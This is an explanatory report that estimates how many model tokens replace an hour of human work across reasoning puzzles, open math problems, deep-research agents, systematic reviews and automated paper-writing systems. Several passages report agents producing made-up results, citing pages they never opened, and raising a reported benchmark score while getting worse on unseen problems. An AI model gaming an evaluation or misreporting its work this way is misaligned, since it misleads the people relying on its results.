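*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between trace length and people's average times, so trace length accounts for 12% to 79% of the variation in human times. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found weaker correlations on ARC puzzles, from 0.16 to 0.30 across five reasoning models.

Reading time could explain part of the match. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems that involve choosing the best of several explanations. People took longer on longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67. But with question length controlled for, a clear correlation remained between people and at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

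These correlations show that models tend to write more on problems that take people longer, but none of them gives the number of tokens that replaces an hour of human thought. Suppose two puzzles take a person 10 and 60 seconds, and a model writes 200 and 1,200 tokens on them, or 72,000 tokens per human hour. A model that wrote ten times as much on both puzzles would match the human times equally well, but would use 720,000 tokens per hour. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two open models at three effort settings and found that the match with human times stayed almost the same.

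### Why length is a poor measure of effort

Reasoning models tend to write more when they fail. On the ARC puzzles, all five models wrote longer traces for wrong answers than for right ones, while people spent slightly less time on the puzzles they got wrong. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, models also took longer on the surgery exam questions they got wrong. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. Failed attempts therefore account for a disproportionate share of the compute used per right answer.

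A short trace doesn't always mean that a problem was easy. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Shojaee and colleagues in which models' reasoning effort collapsed just as the problems became hard. In its own experiments, larger reasoning budgets did not make models less biased. The models also did not use tokens in line with the requested budget, so a conversion factor has to be based on the tokens actually used.

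*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that some traces from the model QwQ were far longer than the longest from DeepSeek R1, and attributes the difference to training. Longer traces were barely more accurate. Only two models showed a significant correlation between length and score, both below 0.2.

Settings can affect the amount of reasoning even more than training does. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested models on simple choices under various kinds of influence. In one condition, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. A person would take the same time to choose regardless of the model's setting, so changing that setting alone can change the conversion factor for that choice more than 100-fold.

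### Exams and competitions

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, so the human time is well defined. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points under the same time limits, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder. The team told Scientific American that it had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours and that the gains were surprising.

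OpenAI did not say how many tokens the model used, but its speed allows a rough estimate. At 50 tokens per second, one trace running for all nine hours would contain 1.6 million tokens, or 180,000 per human hour. If the model ran 32 traces in parallel, the total would be 5.8 million tokens per human hour. These human hours are also unusually productive, since few mathematicians could win a gold medal.

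GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, is the best-known test of graduate-level science. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. At $10 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys 30,000 tokens, so a 75% score works out to 40,000 tokens per correct answer. If an expert needs half an hour per question, that is 80,000 tokens per human hour. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for far less money.

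FrontierMath is harder to convert. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) on the hardest tier. OpenAI has since reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The usual limit is a million tokens per attempt.

| Problems | Human time | Tokens | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, one trace throughout | 9 hours for six problems | 1.6 million | 180,000 |
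| GPQA Diamond, o3 | 30 minutes each (assumed) | 40,000 per correct answer | 80,000 |
| FrontierMath, usual limit | 40 hours each (assumed) | up to 1 million per attempt | up to 25,000 |

Whether harder problems need fewer tokens per hour, as they seem to in the table, depends on the assumed human times. If a specialist solved a FrontierMath problem in five hours instead of 40, the table's last figure would be 200,000 tokens per hour.

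### The inference behind 372 open problems

Open problems in mathematics are much closer to a researcher's work than exams are. OpenAI gave about 4,000 of them to an unreleased model, and on October 6, 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems where the model had made progress. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute.

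In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. At 50 tokens per second, a single trace would contain only 540,000 tokens after three hours, so their range implies 2 to 37 parallel traces or a faster model. Outsiders can't check the estimate because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results and published no full traces.

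*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) uses different data and estimates that solving nine problems took a mean of 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP and $110 each. Binder's separate estimate for the Navier–Stokes problem implies about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per output token. At that rate, the nine problems took about 5 million tokens each, well within Leech and colleagues' range. By his estimate, AI companies spent an average of $940 on formalising a proof so that a computer could check it, over eight times as much as on finding one.

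Binder assumes that each problem would take a mathematician about as long as an average paper, or 0.37 years of full-time research. At 1,920 working hours a year, that is 710 hours. He considers this a rough lower bound, since Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, though a counterexample can come quickly to someone with the right idea.

| Work | Tokens per result | Tokens per human hour | Cost per human hour |
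|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's nine problems | 5 million | 7,600 | $0.15 |
| October release, successes only | 1 to 20 million | 1,400 to 28,000 | $0.14 to $1.40 |
| October release, all 4,000 problems | 11 to 215 million | 15,000 to 300,000 | $1.50 to $15 |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | 180 million | $3,800 |

The nine problems took about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per human hour, roughly a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. The successful runs in the October release used fewer tokens per human hour than the 30,000 that Epoch AI assumes a person thinks in an hour.

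The third row assumes that each unsolved problem used as much inference as a solved one. Since models tend to write more when they fail, the true figure may be higher. The row also counts partial results as successes. OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, and counting only those raises the estimate to between 24,000 and 480,000 tokens per hour.

The third row includes the model's failures, so it suits estimates of how much it takes to work through a list of open problems. As a comparison with people, it has the same flaw as METR's timings, because it counts the model's failures but not people's. The second row avoids this by leaving out the failures on both sides.

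OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, says that finding solutions to ten long-standing problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens, or $200 each. At 710 hours per problem, that is $0.28 per human hour. But this figure covers only the solved problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI also tried other major problems without success and did not disclose how many.

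### The cost of the hardest problems

The three-hour average leaves out some of the most important results. OpenAI used a different procedure to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they had not been ruled out, and Leech and colleagues suspect that this proof took far more compute.

The best figures for a hard problem come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI's agents proved that, in the equations for fluid flow, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens, not counting anything the agents read, including each other's messages. If 10,000 agents had run for all 88 hours, each would have written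 about 41 tokens per second, the speed of one ordinary reasoning trace.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Binder estimates $2.7 million. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems in the effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's API prices, which works out to $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone.

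The table's figure of 180 million tokens per hour is right only if the proof replaced one paper's worth of work, which is hardly plausible for a problem that had been open for about 90 years. The figure would fall to the range for METR's software tasks, 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour, if the proof replaced 68 to 680 years of one mathematician's work. Mathematicians may well have spent that much time on the problem, but nobody knows how much more they would have needed to solve it.

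Nearly 100 of the agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. At the same writing speed, they would have written about 740 million tokens, or a million per human hour if the work replaced one paper.

People also steered the Navier–Stokes effort. After the first success, OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new proof to build on. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The winning group had received this kind of guidance, so its 130 billion tokens replaced mathematicians' time only with help from people.

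## How many tokens do literature reviews and research reports take?

To review a literature, a model must first read a great deal of other people's text, whereas a model proving a theorem mostly reads its own reasoning. *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes a system that writes survey articles, using 128 million input tokens and generating 400,000 output tokens per survey, a ratio of 320 to 1.

### What a research agent does, step by step

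A deep-research agent is a model that searches the web or another collection of documents and writes a report with citations. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe seven that they entered in a contest for such systems. In the most expensive one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a research plan, and a separate call, given only the user's request, lists up to eight further points that the answer must cover. The agent then searches about 31 times, typically for ten passages each time. It saves the useful passages, and the rest disappear from its context after one turn. Finally, it writes a report of up to 1,024 words. In two related systems, a program then flags sentences without citations, and another call to the model reviews the draft once.

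Larger systems divide the reading among several agents. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* describes Anthropic's system, in which a lead agent plans the work, sends out three to five sub-agents in parallel and combines their findings. A separate pass then adds the citations. When Anthropic asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, this system found them, while a single agent searching the companies one by one failed.

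In a 2025 account quoted by Willison, Anthropic says that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. These multiples are hard to convert into token counts without knowing how long a chat is. If a chat were a single message of the 4,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes for ChatGPT, a multi-agent system would use about 60,000 tokens. The lowest figure among Zendel and colleagues' systems was 216,000 tokens per report.

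Other measurements from 2026 are higher still. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, ran an open-source system with a planner, a supervisor, several researchers and a reporter. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system visited 263 web pages for an average report of 5,800 words. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) had agents answer questions from an archive of scanned financial records.

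| Task | Input tokens | Share cached | Output tokens | Input per output token | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cited report (Zendel and colleagues) | 700,000 | 53% | 10,500 | 67 | $2.82 |
| Longer report (Sabharwal and colleagues) | 2.6 million | | 157,000 | 16 | |
| Archive question, GPT-6.1 Sol (*TreasuryQA Bench*) | 2.8 million | 96% | 6,000 | 470 | $0.62 |
| Survey article (*SurveyWeave*) | 128 million | 96% | 400,000 | 320 | $27.82 |

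Even in the output, most tokens are not part of the report. The short report in the first row has 937 words, or about 1,250 tokens, which is an eighth of the agent's output and less than 0.2% of all the tokens it processed.

Most of a survey's input is earlier text that the agents reread from the cache. At the full price of $2 per million tokens, the input for one survey would cost about $256. With caching, *SurveyWeave* spends $12.33 on cached input, $9.53 on new input, $4.01 on output and another $2 mostly on drawing figures.

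The choice of model affects the price even more. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a report cost $2.13 with OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and just over a cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 170-fold difference.

### Do more tokens make a better report?

Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in its agents' performance. Later results show a less consistent relationship. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 203 research requests from everyday life and work, and graded each report against about 20 requirements. Agents that took more steps tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol took the most steps, 86 per task, and met 63% of the requirements by weight. But Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each wrote about 49,000 tokens, and scored 56% and 49%.

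Asking an agent to revise its work without telling it what is missing seems to achieve little. When Sabharwal and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to review and improve its own report, it used 45% more input tokens than on the first version, and its score fell by half a point. Feedback about what the research had missed raised the score by eight points for a similar number of tokens. That feedback came from a model that could see which of an expert's grading criteria the report had failed. A scientist who wants the same improvement has to find the gaps herself, and that time belongs in *h*, the hours people spend instructing and checking the agent.

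These benchmarks grade agents against lists of requirements or against each other, rather than against a human-written report, so the chance of success, *p*, depends on what score counts as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% on a fifth of the *LifeSearch* tasks, so it needs about 1.25 attempts per success if meeting half the requirements is enough. It might need many more if a competent researcher would have met nearly all of them.

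### Eight hours of analyst work

Online discussions have cited a figure of 7 to 30 million tokens for eight hours of analyst work. It is based on *AI Value Capture*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) compare what the firm paid for tokens on some of its own tasks, such as building financial models, with the cost of having people do them. They also estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 costs $0.99 per million tokens in this kind of work, although its list prices are $5 for input and $25 for output. The forum estimate comes from taking a token cost of $7 to $30 per eight hours of work from the article's examples and dividing it by about $1 per million tokens.

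The average price of $0.99 per million tokens is consistent with SemiAnalysis's token use. SemiAnalysis reads about 300 tokens for each one it writes, and over 90% of its input comes from the cache at $0.50 per million. If 91% is cached, the average comes to $0.99.

Literature reviews and research reports take 0.9 to 3.8 million tokens per hour of human work. At most a tenth of the input is new, and only 3,000 to 12,000 of the tokens are output, about as many as an expert typist types in an hour.

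The examples are probably favourable, because Nishball and colleagues chose them and the token figures leave out the time people spent on instructions and checking. Their firm's total use also suggests this. The firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 31 million per working hour. At the rate in the examples, each employee's tokens would replace the work of 8 to 36 more people. More likely, most of the tokens go to less efficient uses, or to work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The article mentions tasks that the firm couldn't have done before.

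### From 269 minutes to 36

In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) studied two products from the AI company Perplexity. Search answers questions, and Computer is an agent that carries out whole tasks. When the same user gave both products nearly identical requests, Computer worked for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. They estimate that Computer cut the average time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%.

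The 269 minutes are for someone who gets answers from Search and does everything else by hand, so the baseline already includes help from AI. The 36 minutes are for someone who delegates the task to Computer and supervises it. They consist of Computer's 26 minutes and ten minutes of supervision, an assumption stated in Yang's own article, also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*.

The team estimated the human times instead of measuring them. It took each action that Computer had performed, such as creating a file, and assigned it the time an experienced person would need. If the agent takes unnecessary steps, this method makes the human time look longer. However, estimates by a language model gave similar results, and Yang calculates that Computer would still be faster if the assumed times were seven times too long.

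The study gives no token counts, so it provides no conversion factor. It does suggest that *h* could be as small as about two minutes per human hour (ten minutes of supervision for 269 minutes of work).

### Systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question and combine the results under rules fixed in advance. It is among the most laborious kinds of literature work because people must screen thousands of records to find a handful of relevant studies. According to the UBC Wiki, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) presents otto-SR, which uses GPT-4.1 to screen records and o3-mini to extract data.

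| | otto-SR | Two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept in screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected in screening | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The otto-SR team then reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its medical reviews, in two days. The team estimates that this work would take people about 12 work-years, which is about one work-year, or 1,920 hours, per review. The often-quoted figure of over a year for a systematic review measures calendar time, so it doesn't show how many hours people worked.

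The work-year figure may overstate how much human work otto-SR did, because people had already chosen the questions and set the rules for these reviews, and otto-SR mainly did screening and extraction. But otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64, and the reviewers would have needed more hours than they spent to match that.

The abstracts don't give otto-SR's token use, but the number of records allows a rough estimate. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports 146,276 records for the 12 reviews in a 2026 abstract, or about 12,200 per review. If screening a record takes 1,000 tokens, including instructions, and the system reads 200 full articles of 15,000 tokens twice each, a review takes about 12 million tokens for screening and 6 million for the articles, or 18 million in all. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost $36.

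### Tokens per human hour

The table assumes that a person needs four hours for the short report and a working month for the survey article.

| Work | Human time | Tokens per human hour | New input and output only | Inference cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cited report | 4 hours (assumed) | 180,000 | 85,000 | $0.71 |
| Analyst work at SemiAnalysis | 8 hours | 0.9 to 3.8 million | up to 90,000 to 390,000 | $0.90 to $3.80 |
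| Survey article | 160 hours (assumed) | 800,000 | 35,000 | $0.17 |
| Systematic review | 1,920 hours | 9,500 (estimated) | 9,500 | $0.02 |

The totals differ by a factor of up to 400, or about 40 when cached text is excluded. The systematic review is lowest mainly because screening consists of thousands of short, separate decisions. The model reads each record once and doesn't keep it in context, while the survey-writing agents carry a long context from step to step. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) also found that, in paper searches with older OpenAI models, agents that kept a growing context through 14 to 20 tool calls cost about eight times as much as one that scored each paper in a short, separate call.

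How much a system reads also depends on its design. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes a program that uses 2.5 million input tokens in its writing stage, a fiftieth of *SurveyWeave*'s total, to write a survey as long as a human-written one. Without a common measure of quality, we cannot tell whether *SurveyWeave*'s additional tokens improve the result.

### Checking the citations

Citations were the weakest part of the reports that Zendel and colleagues graded during development. Systems based on OpenAI's models averaged 0.17 out of 2 on citations. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's agent gave 53 citations per report and OpenAI's gave 17. Anthropic's agent never used its tool for opening web pages, so it cited pages based on what the search had returned.

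Suppose a reader takes three minutes to open a source and confirm that it supports the claim. Checking the 28 citations in the short report then takes 83 minutes, or 21 minutes for each hour of human work the report replaces. If the reader's time costs $60 an hour, the checking costs about 30 times as much as the inference.

A second model can do some of this checking cheaply. In *SurveyWeave*, checking claims costs $0.81 per survey, 3% of the total. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), programs that look for errors in an agent's work used about 6,000 to 53,000 tokens per run, few compared with the run itself. Reliability is the harder problem. The best of the 11 automatic graders that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with experts on 84% of decisions.

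Whether the savings are as large as Yang and colleagues estimate depends on how long people actually spend checking the AI's work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks in fields such as data analysis and writing. The agents worked at least 88% faster and 90% more cheaply, but their work was worse and some of it was made up. People who handed their work over to AI became 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to verify and debug the results. The tools were older than Computer, which may partly explain why the findings differ from Yang's. But the study observed how people worked, whereas Yang and colleagues assumed that supervision takes ten minutes. By their calculation, the time saving disappears only if supervision takes four hours, 24 times as long as they assumed.

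### Finding the papers it missed

For the Cochrane reviews, a revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* adds that two people verified otto-SR's screening and extraction before the final analysis, but it doesn't give the hours this took. If otto-SR wrongly keeps 2.1% of 12,200 records, both people would have to check about 250 irrelevant records. At five minutes per record for each person, this would take 43 hours in total. If each person also spent two hours on each of ten included studies, that would add 40 hours. The combined 83 hours would cost about $5,000, compared with $36 for the tokens, but would be only 4% of a work-year.

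To find relevant studies that the system wrongly rejected, someone has to check the rejected records. If two people each spent a minute on each of the 12,000 rejected records, they would need about 400 hours in total, a fifth of the work-year that the system was supposed to save. Checking a sample doesn't help much, because relevant studies are so rare. Someone who reads 300 rejected records and finds nothing relevant can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of all the rejected records are relevant. But 1% of 12,000 is 120 studies, and a typical review in this set had only about ten to find.

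The otto-SR team instead compared the system's choices with published reviews and found that it wrongly excluded a median of zero studies. This comparison takes much less work than rereading everything, but it tests the system only on questions that people have already reviewed.

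## What does an AI-written research paper cost in inference?

A system that writes research papers must produce new results, not just draw on existing text as a literature review does. It usually works in five stages: it proposes an idea, writes and runs experiments, analyses the results, drafts a manuscript and has a model review the draft. Most such systems study machine learning, where experiments are programs and need no laboratory.

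### From $15 to 31 cents

The first well-known system was the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2024. It started from templates, small working programs that people had written for each topic. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a paper on the system, puts the cost of this template-based version at $10 to $15 per paper. Each run produced several papers and took about 12 hours on eight H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $192 per run, adding about $10 to the cost of each paper in a run of 20.

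Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) reported a lower cost of $2.33 per paper for *Agent Laboratory*, which starts from a person's idea, when it ran on GPT-4o. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reported a cost of 31 cents for a bioinformatics manuscript. Its system puts each manuscript through 60 rounds of improvement, including six longer research cycles in which it runs experiments. These rounds raised the quality score by 18 points out of 100, while an earlier set-up with 20 rounds that changed only the prose raised it by less than two.

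Human reviewers rated *Agent Laboratory*'s papers 3.8 out of 10 on average, while automated reviewers gave them 6.1. In 2025, Sakana's team generated a batch of papers with a newer version of the AI Scientist, picked three and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, though workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does. The team withdrew it as planned. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), papers by another system, CycleResearcher, scored 5.36 on ICLR's scale, while accepted papers averaged 5.69.

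Rejected papers and human selection can cost more than generating the accepted paper. Suppose a team generates 20 papers at $15 each, spends half an hour reading each one, submits the best three and has one accepted. The accepted paper took $300 of model calls and ten hours of reading. If the readers are paid $60 an hour, the total is $900, or 60 times the advertised $15.

### Which stage uses the tokens

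Running experiments takes far more tokens than anything else in AlphaLab, a Morgan Stanley system that produces results but doesn't write a manuscript (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *ALPHALAB*). One agent explores the data and reads earlier research. Others write the code to score the experiments and check it for errors. A strategist agent then proposes up to 50 experiments, and worker agents program them, run them on four H100 chips and report the results.

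A campaign of 50 experiments used 74 to 195 million input tokens and 1 to 3.4 million output tokens, and cost $120 to $200. The experiment stage used 97 to 98% of the tokens. Each model call includes material such as the rankings, the accumulated notes and earlier reports. In one campaign with GPT-5.2, the average call had 29,000 input tokens and 340 output tokens. The strategist's input grows as results accumulate, so late experiments cost more than early ones.

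Exploring the data took only 1 to 2% of the tokens, but when Hogan and colleagues skipped it, the final result was 12.5% worse. Five repeats of the full experiment stage differed by only about 6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss.

Automated review is also cheap. One reviewing system in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reads about 404,000 tokens and writes 12,000 per review, for $0.50. *ScholarPeer* (2026), which also searches the literature, uses 455,000 tokens in total and costs $1.20. Revising a paper in response to reviews is much more expensive. *AppliedScientist* (2026) spends about $65 revising an existing paper over five rounds of review, mostly on model calls for planning and running new experiments. The revisions don't always improve the paper. For one paper that the system's own reviewer had scored 6, the five revisions scored 4, 4, 6, 6 and 4. A separate reviewer's score fell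 from 6.8 to 6.5.

Published costs usually leave out failed and preliminary work. The seven AlphaLab campaigns with published token counts cost about $1,240, but all the runs, including repeats and tests with parts removed, cost about $2,500. Another 33 experiments with a smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, cost $40 and produced no valid results because the model never programmed the scoring formula correctly. The mathematics paper *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of its AI use, with separate prices for new input, cached input and output, but some sessions have no token count because nobody recorded their use or the software didn't show it.

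### Ten weeks of experiments

Tokens can be the smallest part of the cost. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent design an image-recognition network over ten weeks. The agent proposed and tested about 100 changes, one at a time. For each change, it wrote the code, submitted a training job and stopped until the job had finished. It kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise went back to the previous version.

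The study used about 2,400 GPU-hours, or $4,800 at $2 an hour. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't log the tokens, but estimate them at tens of millions. At the average prices AlphaLab paid, those tokens would cost between $10 and $220. People also spent one to two hours a day watching for problems while the agent was active. If it was active every working day, they spent 50 to 100 hours in total, or $3,000 to $6,000 at $60 an hour.

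| Project | Tokens | Model calls | Chip-hours | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, one paper | | $10–15 | 96 per run of several papers | |
| AppliedScientist, one revision | | most of $65 | 9 | |
| AlphaLab, 50 experiments | 75–199 million | $120–200 | 48–192 ($100–600) | |
| Ten-week study, about 100 changes | tens of millions (estimated) | $10–220 (calculated) | 2,400 | up to 50–100 |

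The ten-week agent tested twice as many ideas as an AlphaLab campaign, probably with fewer tokens. It worked alone and used no tokens while it waited in queues or for training to finish. That waiting took up about 90% of the ten weeks, so we can infer almost nothing about its token use from its running time. Other systems also spend much of their time waiting. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that experiments, including the wait for chips, took 57 to 69% of the time when their agents pursued one plan at a time.

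The hours of oversight also understate how much people contributed. People set the question, told the agent to look for structural changes when its progress stalled, and later gave it a list of five possible directions. The agent tried versions of all five. Safdar and Saadeldin don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a researcher, and no person attempted the same problem. A conversion factor would also depend heavily on when the count stopped, because the first change raised accuracy on a small image benchmark from 70% to 91%, about 80% of the total gain there, and the rest came from dozens of later experiments.

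### How Kosmos got to six months of work

In *Kosmos*, the launch announcement for a system of the same name, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that one run can do the equivalent of six months of a scientist's work. Edison Scientific, the San Francisco company behind the system, charged $200 per run, a price they called heavily discounted. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research question, and Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, some searching the literature and others analysing the data, and uses the results to choose the next ones. It finishes by writing three or four reports.

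The six months come from a poll. Seven scientists who had tried Kosmos estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same findings, and their average was 6.14 months. The technical report, by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), also called *Kosmos*, adds a second estimate based on what the system does in an average run:

> 1,500 papers × 15 minutes + 166 analyses × 2 hours = 707 hours

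At 174 working hours a month, this is 4.1 months. Rodriques and Hinks's third piece of evidence is that Kosmos reproduced three findings that people had already made. Each had taken the original researchers about four months, though nobody knows how much of that time they spent on the finding.

The tally is weak evidence because it counts the system's actions, whether or not they were useful. Few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to analyse one dataset. Rodriques and Hinks chose two hours per analysis to match METR's estimates for agents, but METR's time horizons come from software tasks and don't show how long a person needs for a typical data analysis. The poll is at least about the findings, but it has the usual problems of asking users how much time AI saved them. Rodriques and Hinks themselves call such estimates "intrinsically suspect".

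The poll also suggests that longer runs are less efficient. The scientists judged 20 cycles to be worth only about twice as much human time as five. If every cycle uses the same number of tokens, each claimed hour in the last 15 cycles took about three times as many tokens as in the first five. Rodriques and Hinks report that longer runs are more likely to follow correlations that are due to chance, and expect that very long runs might even become less valuable.

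### Tokens per claimed hour

Edison's only published token count for Kosmos is "tens of millions of tokens". Reading 1,500 papers at 15,000 tokens each would take about 22 million tokens. The 166 analyses would add 43 million if each took 260,000 tokens, which is about the most that GPT-5's typical successful run used on METR's one-to-two-hour tasks. The total would be roughly 66 million tokens, or 93,000 for each of the 707 hours.

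This figure assumes that one run is enough and that nobody checks the reports. But Edison's staff often run Kosmos several times on the same question. Outside scientists judged 102 statements from three reports and found 79% accurate. Statements based on data analysis were the most accurate, at 86%. Only 58% of those that interpreted the results or combined them with the literature were accurate, and these are often the statements a scientist would want to publish.

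If a run's reports contain about 120 statements and checking each takes half an hour, a scientist needs 60 hours to check them all. The table adds this time. Its last two rows assume three runs per question, only one of which produces reports worth checking. The last row also assumes the result would have taken a person one month.

| What counts | Human hours replaced | Tokens per hour | Price per hour | Checking per hour |
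|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, Edison's tally | 707 | 93,000 | $0.28 | 5 minutes |
| One run, poll of users | 1,068 | 62,000 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| Three runs, Edison's tally | 707 | 280,000 | $0.85 | 5 minutes |
| Three runs, one month of work | 174 | 1.1 million | $3.45 | 21 minutes |

Tokens per hour rise 18-fold from the second row to the last, without any change in how Kosmos works. At $60 an hour, the checking costs $3,600, six times the price of all three runs.

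A much humbler task gives a more reliable figure. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) describes a program that used GPT-4o to collect data from 278 publications about concrete. It used an average of 257,196 input and 52,362 output tokens per publication, at a cost of $1.17. People needed an average of 21.6 minutes for the same work, so the program used

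> 309,558 tokens ÷ 0.36 hours ≈ 860,000 tokens per human hour

or $3.25 in inference. If someone spends five minutes checking each publication's data, every hour of replaced work needs another 14 minutes of human time. At the study's wage of $20 an hour, that costs $4.60, more than the inference.

Simple data extraction appears to take nine times as many tokens per human hour as original research, which would be surprising if true. The extraction program may be wasteful, since it reads about 17 times the length of a typical article for each publication. But Edison's estimate of 707 hours is more likely to explain most of the difference, by being too high. Nobody has timed a scientist doing what Kosmos does, while the hours people spent extracting data were recorded.

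### Why a finished manuscript can still be wrong

Models can write fluently about bad experiments, so *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents reach the right conclusion. The agents received research questions from published studies of language models and had to design and run their own experiments without seeing the original methods or findings. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of their claims that were correct and the share of the published findings they recovered.

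OpenAI's Codex scored 41.9 at a total cost of $2.21, or an average of $0.15 per task. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 46.7 for $12.67, or $0.84 per task, so it cost almost six times as much for a slightly better score. The Codex cost is an estimate based on its total tokens. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 15 tasks, but the main benchmark has 30, so the real cost per task may be half as much. The agents date from August 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

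One of the studies tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races. Its researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single race label and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the label. Claude Code and one other agent scored zero in all three attempts. An automated pipeline could have turned each of these failed experiments into a complete paper for a few dollars, but the cost per correct result can't be calculated from these attempts because none produced one.

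Wang and colleagues also considered whether the agents had found something true that the original researchers had missed. Only 5 to 11% of the wrong claims were plausible alternatives. Most contradicted the published finding or had nothing to do with the question.

More experiments can make a result look better without making it more reliable. Ding and colleagues had agents search for the best training data for a small model, judged by the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest. Late in the search, the average score on that contest rose from 48% to 54%, while the score on the 2025 contest, which the agents never saw, fell from a peak of 47% to 41%. The tokens used late in the search therefore raised the score a manuscript would report but made the model worse on new problems. AlphaLab had a similar problem in an electricity-forecasting campaign, where some forecast errors were so low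 that Hogan and colleagues suspected the models had access to the answers. They found these cases by reviewing the results themselves, after the automatic checks had missed them.

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof completely once someone has translated it into a formal language. The translation costs far more than generating a manuscript. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), Claude translated seven research papers, using 50 million output tokens and rereading 14.7 billion tokens from the cache. At API prices, that would have cost $13,681, or about $1,950 per paper. The team paid about $1,200 for all seven because it used flat-rate subscriptions.

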